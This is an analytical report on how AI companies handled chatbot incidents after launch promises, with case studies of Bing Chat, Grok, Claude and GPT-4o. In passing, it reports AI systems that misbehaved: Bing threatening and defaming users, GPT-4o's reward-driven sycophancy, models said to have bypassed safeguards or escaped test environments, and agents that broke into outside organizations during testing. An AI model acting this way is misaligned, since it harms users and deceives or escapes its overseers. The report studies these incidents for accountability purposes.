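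The record also depends on which articles the researchers had. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund, the airline promised to update the system, according to *What Comes After Harm?*. Popchanovska and colleagues write that it suspended the chatbot. These accounts could both be true, since the airline could have promised an update and later suspended the chatbot. But a forecaster would classify the response as a statement based on the first account and as a shutdown based on the second. None of the studies based on press reports measured how long companies took to respond, so they can't distinguish an early promise from what the company eventually did.

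### Engineers roll back routinely

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The records cover services such as Azure OpenAI, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. For detailed analysis, they selected high-severity incidents with a documented root cause, and two of the researchers labelled each one by hand. The two researchers' agreement on how engineers had dealt with the incidents was 0.893 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

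| How the incident ended | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Improvised fix for the particular situation | 22.4% |
| Service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Configuration change | 13.0% |
| Infrastructure repair or added capacity | 12.1% |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| New or corrected code | 7.6% |

Returns to an earlier version of the software accounted for 8.9 percentage points of the rollback share, and returns to earlier settings accounted for 6.3. Some of the improvised fixes were usage caps. In one case, a single customer's requests were overloading a service, so engineers temporarily limited how fast that customer could send them. Rollbacks and caps are ordinary tools for engineers, though they make headlines when a company applies them to a popular chatbot.

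The 15.2% isn't directly comparable with the AIAAIC rates because Chen and colleagues included only incidents that had ended. Every case in their data therefore has a resolution, whereas the AIAAIC data include incidents after which the company did nothing. Microsoft also withheld the number of incidents, and other providers may work differently.

Still, engineers have clear reasons to revert so readily. Of these incidents, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and another 35.7% were failed deployments. Nobody disputes that an outage is a fault. If a recent change caused it, engineers know the previous version works, and business customers quickly notice if service isn't restored. In terms of the earlier condition, keeping a promise of reliable service takes little effort, and a breach is almost certain to be noticed.

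A chatbot that insults or flatters people is a harder case because the company may not agree that anything is wrong, the previous version may have the same flaw, and reverting would also remove improvements the company has just advertised. The closest match in Microsoft's records is invalid output (14.5%), which includes poor answers and malfunctioning content filters. Chen and colleagues don't report how often engineers used a rollback for these cases. That figure would help show whether companies hesitate because of the kind of fault or because the public is watching.

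Companies often promise at launch to monitor their products. In the same records, people such as customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents before any automated monitor did, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Users often recognised invalid outputs that the monitors had missed. A company can therefore be sincere in promising to monitor its product and still learn of a failure from its customers.

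### Failures that never reach a database

Because the databases depend on press coverage, their recorded rate of correction is too low if companies quietly fix most of the faults that journalists miss, and too high if companies ignore nearly all of them. No one has measured which is closer to the truth. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which documents a public collection of AI agent failures, lists prevalence estimates and vendor rankings among the uses its data do not support.

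The number of unrecorded events could be very large. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources said that models had bypassed safeguards or escaped from test environments in some cases, and that many cases had not become public. The total under investigation is larger than the 9,001 incidents that the three databases had gathered in more than ten years.

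However, most of these cases probably aren't incidents in the sense used here. Some came from tests designed to make models misbehave, and most had caused no known real-world harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. The report therefore shows that companies hold far more information about their models' misbehaviour than outsiders can use, but not that databases miss nearly all the failures that hurt people.

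Some hidden incidents affected outsiders. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organizations, the first in April 2026, by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No database could have attributed the three intrusions to Anthropic until Anthropic searched its records and published the result. A company that searches less thoroughly, or doesn't disclose what it finds, will appear to have a better record.

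### Adding launch assurances to the record

None of the four studies of company responses recorded what the companies had said at launch. Xiao's team counted 109 incidents in which companies changed a design, but nobody knows whether those companies had promised more than the others. The published base rates would look the same whether specific assurances doubled the chance of a correction or made no difference.

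Incidents in these databases are hard to match to launch assurances. An entry in the AI Incident Database gives the date of the incident, a description, the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed and the linked reports, but has no field for the product's version or launch date. Many incidents also have no relevant launch post. In 9.4% of the entries that Richards and colleagues studied, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, usually because the incident involved an anonymous deepfake.

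Two studies come closer to answering this question by comparing earlier company documents with incidents, though they test whether companies foresaw risks rather than how they handled incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues used SEC filings, which excluded private companies such as OpenAI, a company linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. They also describe work by Rao and co-authors, who compared model cards with recorded incidents and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

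A study of launch assurances could start with incidents in which one company both built and released the product. Researchers would retrieve archived copies of the launch post and system card. One group of coders would label each assurance as generic or specific without knowing about the incident, because a coder who knew that the company had behaved well might read a vague sentence as a promise. A second group would label the company's response and its date without seeing the launch post. Both groups should attach a quotation to every label, as Allmendinger's team did, so that others can check the coding.

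Researchers could then compare response rates after specific and generic assurances. Comparing across all companies would show whether assurances improve a forecast, while comparing only launches by the same company would show whether they improve it beyond knowing which company is involved. Researchers should also compare incidents of similar severity, because a company may respond quickly to serious harm whatever it said at launch.

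If companies changed the design in 10% of cases after a generic assurance and 20% after a specific one, such a study would need about 200 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In March 2025, the AI Incident Database held only 174 incidents in which a large technology company had built and deployed the system and users were harmed, and 41 of those were Tesla crashes. The merged databases are now much larger, but specific assurances are scarce, so that group would be harder to fill. For now, the evidence comes from individual cases where both the launch statement and the company's later conduct are on record.

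## Usage caps and persona restrictions: Bing Chat, Grok and Claude

Bing Chat is one of the best-documented cases of a company restricting a chatbot soon after launching it. Microsoft published its assurances, its diagnosis of the fault and most of its later changes to the limits, and reporters were among the first testers.

### What Microsoft said in February 2023

Microsoft's launch post spoke only generically of safeguards and systems "responsible by design", but some other statements the company made that week were more useful to a forecaster.

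Five days before Bing Chat's launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the company's internal rules in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), which the launch post linked to. Smith wrote that the rules set out practical ways of "identifying, measuring and mitigating harms ahead of time". He said that staff testing OpenAI's model without safeguards had found it could repeat stereotypes and invent convincing falsehoods, but he did not mention hostility towards users.

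Microsoft also explained in the launch post that it had opened the full product only to people on a waitlist because it wanted "critical feedback" from real use as it expanded the preview to millions of people. Chief executive Satya Nadella said at the launch that developers could not bring AI into line with social norms in a lab and had to do it "out in the world" (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*). Executives devoted a whole session of the event to responsible AI, but Fortune (2023) found that they described their safeguards "without providing all that much detail".

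### Hostile conversations

Some testers soon got alarming replies. The chatbot compared Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press (AP), to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It also claimed to have evidence tying him to a 1990s murder, according to an AP story published by NBC DFW, *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it was called Sydney and loved him, and insisted that he did not love his spouse. Roose said he could not sleep afterwards, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023).

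In its first response, on 15 February, Microsoft wrote that Bing could become repetitive or give answers out of line with "our designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. It thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that most people would not run into the problem, and that it might need to add a tool for restarting a conversation.

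But the AP had received defensive answers after only a few questions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the agency it was "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

### The cap and how Microsoft explained it

Two days later, Microsoft imposed the cap of five turns per session and fifty per day. In its notice, the company again blamed long sessions and did not mention insults, threats or distressed users.

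Microsoft suggested in the notice that the cap would affect few people. It wrote that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the second figure is little help in judging the cap's effect. Microsoft defined a turn as a question plus a reply, so if each of those counts as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, five times the new limit. Microsoft did not say what share of conversations went past five turns.

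The new limit was also only a third of the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said problems began. The company may have wanted a safety margin, or it may have found, as the AP had, that problems could start sooner.

The daily cap is harder to explain, because clearing the conversation after five turns already deals with long sessions, however many a user starts. Microsoft may have wanted to discourage people from provoking the chatbot for hours, or to save money. Executives at the launch had declined to say what an AI answer cost, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of a ChatGPT exchange at single-digit cents, according to Fortune. At an assumed 2 cents per turn, someone who used all fifty turns would cost Microsoft $1 a day. Microsoft did not give cost as a reason, so that explanation is only a guess.

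Microsoft also imposed a persona restriction that its notice did not mention. Within a week, Bing was ending conversations when users asked about its feelings. When a reporter then asked whether they had said something wrong, Bing returned several blank responses, according to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023). Questions about Sydney had the same effect. A spokesperson told the reporter that Microsoft would keep tuning its "techniques and limits" during the preview.

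### Loosening the restrictions

Microsoft began to relax the cap after four days. In Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the Bing team said that many testers wanted longer chats back and that it was working on how to restore them responsibly. Endicott (2023) noted in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* that the product had launched with no turn limits. The table combines the team's announcements with reports by Digital Trends (2023), Neowin (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

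| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25–26 March (test) | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The session limit was therefore back at 15, the length at which Microsoft had reported problems, 24 days after the company imposed the cap. By June it was 30. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president who announced several of the increases, said in March that engineers were making steady progress on the "quality of experience". But Microsoft did not publish figures on how often the chatbot still became hostile, so outsiders could not tell whether engineers had fixed the fault or the company had become more willing to accept it after press coverage declined.

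Microsoft also loosened the persona restriction within about two weeks of imposing it. Around the end of February it introduced a tone selector that let users choose "Precise", "Balanced" or "Creative" replies. In the release notes announcing the selector, Microsoft said it had also changed some behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive.

In April, Microsoft described its precautions more fully in *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on its approach to responsible AI. *The new Bing* lists the turn limit with content filters as a measure for mitigating harms, but its description of the fault had barely changed. Microsoft called the fault "conversational drift" and said that long sessions could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone.

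Microsoft acknowledged harm within days of the cap, though not in the notice that explained it. On 21 February, Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering, wrote that his team still had to work on "preventing offensive and harmful content" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

### The case for a limited preview

In its defence, Microsoft said it had released the chatbot to a limited group to find such faults. The Bing team wrote that long, intricate sessions would not typically come up in internal testing. Mehdi told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful" out of as many as a million previews. He said Microsoft had expected to find a few and did not regret the release.

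Microsoft had said on launch day that one purpose of the preview was to collect feedback, so it did not invent this explanation afterwards. A waitlist also exposes fewer people to the chatbot than a general release, and Microsoft did not let child accounts sign up. The preview let the company change the product daily while it was still learning how people used it.

Microsoft nevertheless ran a large experiment, with testers in more than 169 countries in the first week. Narayanan accepted that companies could not anticipate every conversation without falling behind competitors, but he thought this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that companies should keep such systems in the lab until they are fully tested and safe.

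Microsoft's April paper weakens the claim that only the public could have found the fault. By then the company was testing Bing with simulated users, which held whole conversations designed to draw out harmful replies, and was using GPT-4 to label the results. This shows that a lab can test conversations as well as single answers, though it doesn't prove that the same method would have worked before February.

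Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed" and told him that nobody would believe his complaints. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled what Roose and others saw three months later. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but Microsoft may already have learned of them from the India trial.

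OpenAI had also cautioned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) adds that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there and later confirmed it. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft had cited GPT-4 as a model that the board reviewed. The board could have reviewed it after the Indian test, but Microsoft's account did not mention that the test had bypassed the board.

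A preview is useful only if the company acts on the problems it reveals. It is still unclear who at Microsoft knew about the Indian complaint. If no one responsible for the launch had seen it, the company's monitoring failed. If someone had, Microsoft has a much weaker case that it needed a public preview to discover the problem.

### What Microsoft had promised after Tay

Microsoft had faced a similar failure in March 2016, when its Twitter chatbot Tay began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said that users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. It had filtered and stress-tested Tay before launch, but had made a "critical oversight" about that kind of attack.

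Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. It also said it would enter public forums "with great caution" and try to learn without offending people. But it warned that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. It said something similar about Bing seven years later.

The Bing launch was more cautious in some ways. Microsoft used a waitlist, required users to log in and had teams attack the product before release. Scott said Tay had pushed the company to solve such problems before trying again. However, Bing insulted reporters who were not part of any coordinated attack, so preparing for a repeat of Tay would not have been enough. Microsoft's promise to be cautious was too vague for anyone to say the company had broken it.

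Tay was also a misleading precedent for forecasters, because Microsoft had withdrawn that abusive chatbot within a day but kept Bing running and adjusted it. The preview language was more useful, since a company that says it will learn from public use is likely to make changes while the product stays up. But it gave no reason to expect a turn limit, and the safeguards language did not help at all. Even without a launch post, Microsoft's commercial interest in challenging Google would have supported a forecast that it would adjust Bing and keep it running.

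| Entry | Bing Chat |
|---|---|
| Assurance | 7 February 2023: "intentional in implementing safeguards"; feedback from a limited preview would improve the models |
| Incident | Insults, threats and declarations of love, public by mid-February |
| Delay | A few days from the first widely shared screenshots to the cap |
| Response | Explanation, usage cap, session reset and persona restriction |
| New promise | 21 February: raise the daily cap to 100 "soon" and restore longer chats |
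| Fate of the promise | Kept: the daily cap reached 100 on 24 February, and longer chats returned in March |

The only new promise that was easy to check was Microsoft's promise to loosen a restriction. The company kept it within three days, but it had good reason to, since testers were asking for longer chats.

### Grok's repeated explanations

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a change by an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to The Decoder, xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, this time to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with a user's message.

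This time xAI made promises that outsiders could partly check. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

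The next incident came within two months. In early July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". xAI then added an instruction to Grok's public prompt file not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic memes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the new instruction and froze Grok's account on X that evening, though people could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. In a post that day, the company said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

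xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the following night. It called Grok 4 the most intelligent model in the world, which is a claim about ability and gave no indication of how the company would handle failures. The usual order was also reversed, since the company launched the model while it was still dealing with an incident.

On 12 July, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and gave a full explanation. It said an update to code upstream of the chatbot had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of those posts. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault and called the incident isolated, but it was the third time in six months that the company had traced a scandal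 to a change in Grok's instructions or the code around them.

| Entry | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | None specific to this kind of failure | Musk's claim of a "significantly" improved Grok; the May promises also still applied |
| Incident | Unprompted claims about South Africa, 14 May | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler, 8 July |
| Delay | About two days to a public explanation | Same day to the freeze; four days to the full explanation |
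| Response | Restored the earlier prompt | Deleted posts, froze the account, removed code and changed the prompt |
| New promise | Public prompts, stricter review and constant monitoring | A system rebuilt "to prevent further abuse" |
| Fate of the promise | Partly kept | Too vague to settle |

xAI kept its transparency promise in one important respect by publishing the prompts, which let outsiders see when the "politically incorrect" instruction was added and removed. A week after launching Grok 4, the company also posted changes on GitHub after the new model began looking up Musk's views before answering some questions.

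xAI had promised to show every prompt change. But if the old instruction that xAI blamed reached Grok through separate code, as the company's explanation implies, people who read the public file might never have seen it. xAI had also promised constant monitoring, yet the faulty update ran for 16 hours. The company did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise of stricter review.

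xAI's handling of earlier incidents predicted its July response better than anything it said at launch. In February and May, the company blamed an internal change and reversed it, and it did the same in July. The freeze and the long apology were new, but the scandal was also larger. Turkey blocked access to some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted the country's president (Maginative, 2025), so pressure from governments may also have influenced xAI's response.

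### Claude's limits and faults

Companies also cap usage for reasons unrelated to safety. On 28 July 2025, Anthropic told paying users of its chatbot Claude that it would add weekly limits from 28 August, on top of the limits that reset every five hours. It said some customers were running Claude Code, its programming tool, day and night, and others were sharing or reselling accounts. It expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

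Anthropic gave a month's notice of its weekly limits and let subscribers on its more expensive plans buy extra use at its standard rates. Microsoft capped Bing on the day it announced the change and sold no exemptions. These differences help distinguish the two kinds of cap, because a company that considered long use dangerous would be unlikely to allow another month of it or sell users more. Anthropic's limits rationed computing power, so they should not count as incident handling.

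The weekly limits did affect what subscribers had been sold. Anthropic had advertised its $200-a-month plan as offering 20 times the usage of its $20 plan. Under the limits, it told customers to expect 40 to 80 hours a week with its Sonnet 4 model on the $20 plan and 240 to 480 hours on the $200 plan, which is only six times as much. The 20-fold difference could still hold within a five-hour session, but customers who had expected it to hold all week got much less. This resembles the fourth prediction, that companies will narrow a promise that is expensive to keep before openly breaking it.

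Faults in Claude's answers are a better test of incident handling. In August 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, Anthropic traced the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. The second put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the model miss the most likely next word.

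Anthropic reverted some of the faulty changes and promised more sensitive tests, including continuous tests on the systems customers used. It admitted that its existing tests had missed what users were reporting. It also gave an unusually specific assurance: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

The assurance became relevant again in April 2026, when Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after new complaints. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, because users were waiting too long. It called this the wrong trade-off and reversed the change on 7 April. A bug had also made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to write more briefly had made its code worse.

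| Entry | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | May launch of Claude 4: claims of leading coding ability | September 2025: no reduction in quality because of demand or load |
| Incident | Three infrastructure bugs, from 5 August | Less default reasoning, a memory bug and a harmful instruction, from 4 March |
| Delay | 43 days from the first fault to the post-mortem | 50 days from the first change to the post-mortem |
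| Response | Fixes, rollbacks and a post-mortem | Reversals, a fix, a post-mortem and reset usage limits |
| New promise | More sensitive and continuous quality tests | Wider tests and slower introduction of risky changes |
| Fate of the promise | Tests did not prevent the 2026 faults | Outsiders cannot fully check it |

The delays in this table run from the start of each fault, because complaints built up gradually and have no clear first date. They therefore overstate how long Anthropic took to respond after the public learned of each fault.

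Whether the 2026 change broke the September assurance depends on how one reads the assurance. Anthropic reduced the default reasoning to shorten waiting times and did not cite demand or server load. It left the model unchanged, and users could select more reasoning. The assurance was fairly specific but did not explicitly cover reductions made for speed. Many customers, however, would have taken it to mean that Anthropic would not quietly lower quality to speed up responses.

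Anthropic's launch claims about coding ability did not indicate that it would publish detailed post-mortems. Its customer base may better explain why it did. Programmers use Claude for hours a day, can often tell when its work gets worse, and can move to a competitor. Publishing post-mortems for them fits the prediction that companies treat such customers better. A company also risks less by publishing a post-mortem about a bug it has already fixed than one that would expose a flaw in a product it wants to keep selling.

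## Rollbacks and restored models: GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI had two troubled launches in 2025 and after each made promises about how it would treat users next time. Its later releases show which promises it kept.

### The April update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that the model was better at choosing what to remember and at solving scientific and mathematical problems, and that "subtle changes" had made it more proactive. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Both statements were generic, and neither concerned safety.

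Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had promise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the episode. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, meaning that a model seeks the user's approval at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI later said that the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

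By 26 April Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and said a fix was coming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Altman's concession was the only statement from launch week that would have helped a forecaster, and it suggested an adjustment, not a rollback. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, was a better guide. It already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could not easily claim that the model was working as intended. The update was also only days old, and the previous version was ready to use.

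The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. The company did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. It told users that they now had a version with "more balanced responses", but the responses were more balanced only in comparison with those of the version it had just withdrawn.

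### How user ratings outweighed the testers

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as the rollback finished, and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, seven days after the update reached all users. Anthropic took much longer to publish its two post-mortems, though its bugs were harder to trace.

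The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and the company scores them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the primary signal that was "holding sycophancy in check".

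To illustrate this with invented scores, suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can either answer honestly or flatter the user.

| Signal (invented scores) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| User ratings | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Combined score, ratings weighted at 20% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Combined score, ratings weighted at 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 |

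In this example, training favours honesty when ratings make up less than 40% of the score and flattery when they make up more. The example also shows how each change could have looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own. Three changes that each shifted 15% of the weight towards signals favouring agreeable answers would be harmless separately, but together they would shift 45%, passing the threshold. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

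The company then had several chances to catch the fault before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The test group liked the new version and, according to four employees who spoke to the Times, were more likely to return each day. But the test was a poor check on the training, because OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to win those ratings was likely to do well.

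Some of the staff who talk to each new model, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks", warned that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and launched it despite their warning, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. The employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the team never raised its concern in a formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled people who had correctly identified the fault. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

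### What OpenAI promised in May

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second explanation contained more promises than most companies make after an incident.

| Promise of 2 May 2025 | What an outsider could check |
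|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | Very little, since companies rarely announce a blocked launch |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test with interested users "in some cases" | Whether such a test took place, but not whether one was due |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Nothing |
| Improve evaluations and A/B tests, and test for sycophancy before launches | Published test results |
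| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Published test results |
| Announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, whether "subtle" or not | Whether each known change had a timely announcement |
| Explain the known limitations of incremental updates | Whether the announcements list any |

OpenAI's promise to block launches is the most important and one of the hardest to check. It reads like a specific assurance because it names a trigger and an action, but both happen inside the company. The best outside evidence is how later models behaved. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested it with Stanford psychiatrists and found it better at detecting mental health problems. An MIT laboratory also found it significantly better in simulated mental health crises.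 These results suggest that OpenAI trained and tested for the problem, but it could have achieved them without letting a tester's misgivings stop a launch.

Commercial pressure also made this promise harder to keep. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end. Blocking a version that users like would be hardest under such pressure, and outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI would do it.

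The promise to announce updates is much easier to check, because OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to its models. Some later entries are more informative than earlier ones. In August 2024, OpenAI jokingly described a GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it was still working out how to describe changes in behaviour. In March 2026, it said an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would cut teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe". It also announced changes to tone or style in January, February and May 2026.

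But OpenAI did not log every change in time. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the post-mortem, it announced that it was rolling back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, that it had released less than a week earlier. The log has no entry for that release. OpenAI's one-sentence explanation was that its automated monitoring had detected more "content flags". The monitoring worked better than in April, when the company relied heavily on complaints, and the rollback was as routine as those in Microsoft's internal records. It drew far less attention than the April rollback, and the log links to no post-mortem for it.

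OpenAI breached its post-mortem commitment more clearly in 2026. It had said it would try to communicate "even subtle changes" that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. On 10 January, it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering at two settings, because users preferred faster replies. It also reduced the reasoning time at a third setting, "Extended", by mistake. It did not log any of these changes until 4 February, when it corrected the mistake. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended to get more careful answers got less reasoning.

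A third case is less clear, because OpenAI had announced in advance that it would use routing but not how widely. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some messages to GPT-4o with a different model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on 28 September, Turley explained that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" for sensitive and emotional topics. The GPT-5 system card had already described a router that chose between models, and OpenAI had said in a post earlier that month that it would use routing for "acute distress". But The Decoder pointed out that Turley was now describing a much wider range of conversations, and that users learned of a switch only if they asked the chatbot. One subscriber complained of "silent overrides", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

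OpenAI did not keep its promise to explain known limitations for long. In June 2025, it warned, as promised, that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could reduce audio quality and still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements or background music. But none of the chat model updates it logged between October 2025 and August 2026 came with a list of limitations. In September and October 2026, entries on new models in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mostly covered improvements and which plans and features each model supported, and included no weaknesses in the models' answers.

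OpenAI did better with a promise from its first, shorter explanation, that users could choose from several default personalities. By November 2025 ChatGPT offered eight, including "Friendly", "Candid" and "Cynical". Customers wanted this feature and it helped sell the product, so the company had good reason to build it even without the promise.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, calling it its "smartest, fastest, and most useful model yet" (Fortune, 2025). The trouble that followed was over the removal of older models and had little to do with those claims. In its release notes that day, OpenAI listed eight older models that ChatGPT would stop offering, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no notice period. Customers lost the old models as soon as GPT-5 reached their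 accounts.

Three months before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to communicate proactively about changes. It arguably kept that promise, since it announced the removal. But it had not promised to give users time to prepare or said how far ahead it would tell them.

Many users were upset, and some compared the change to losing a close friend. Others had built creative work around GPT-4o's style. On 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". On 12 August he announced that it was available to all paying users and added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

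Turley made a similar promise the same day, in an interview with the technology journalist Alex Heath. He said OpenAI had removed the old models to simplify ChatGPT, not to save money. Heath reports in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that Turley committed to telling people when and how GPT-4o would go, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans". Developers use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software. This promise was more useful than Altman's because it could be compared with how OpenAI treats API and enterprise customers.

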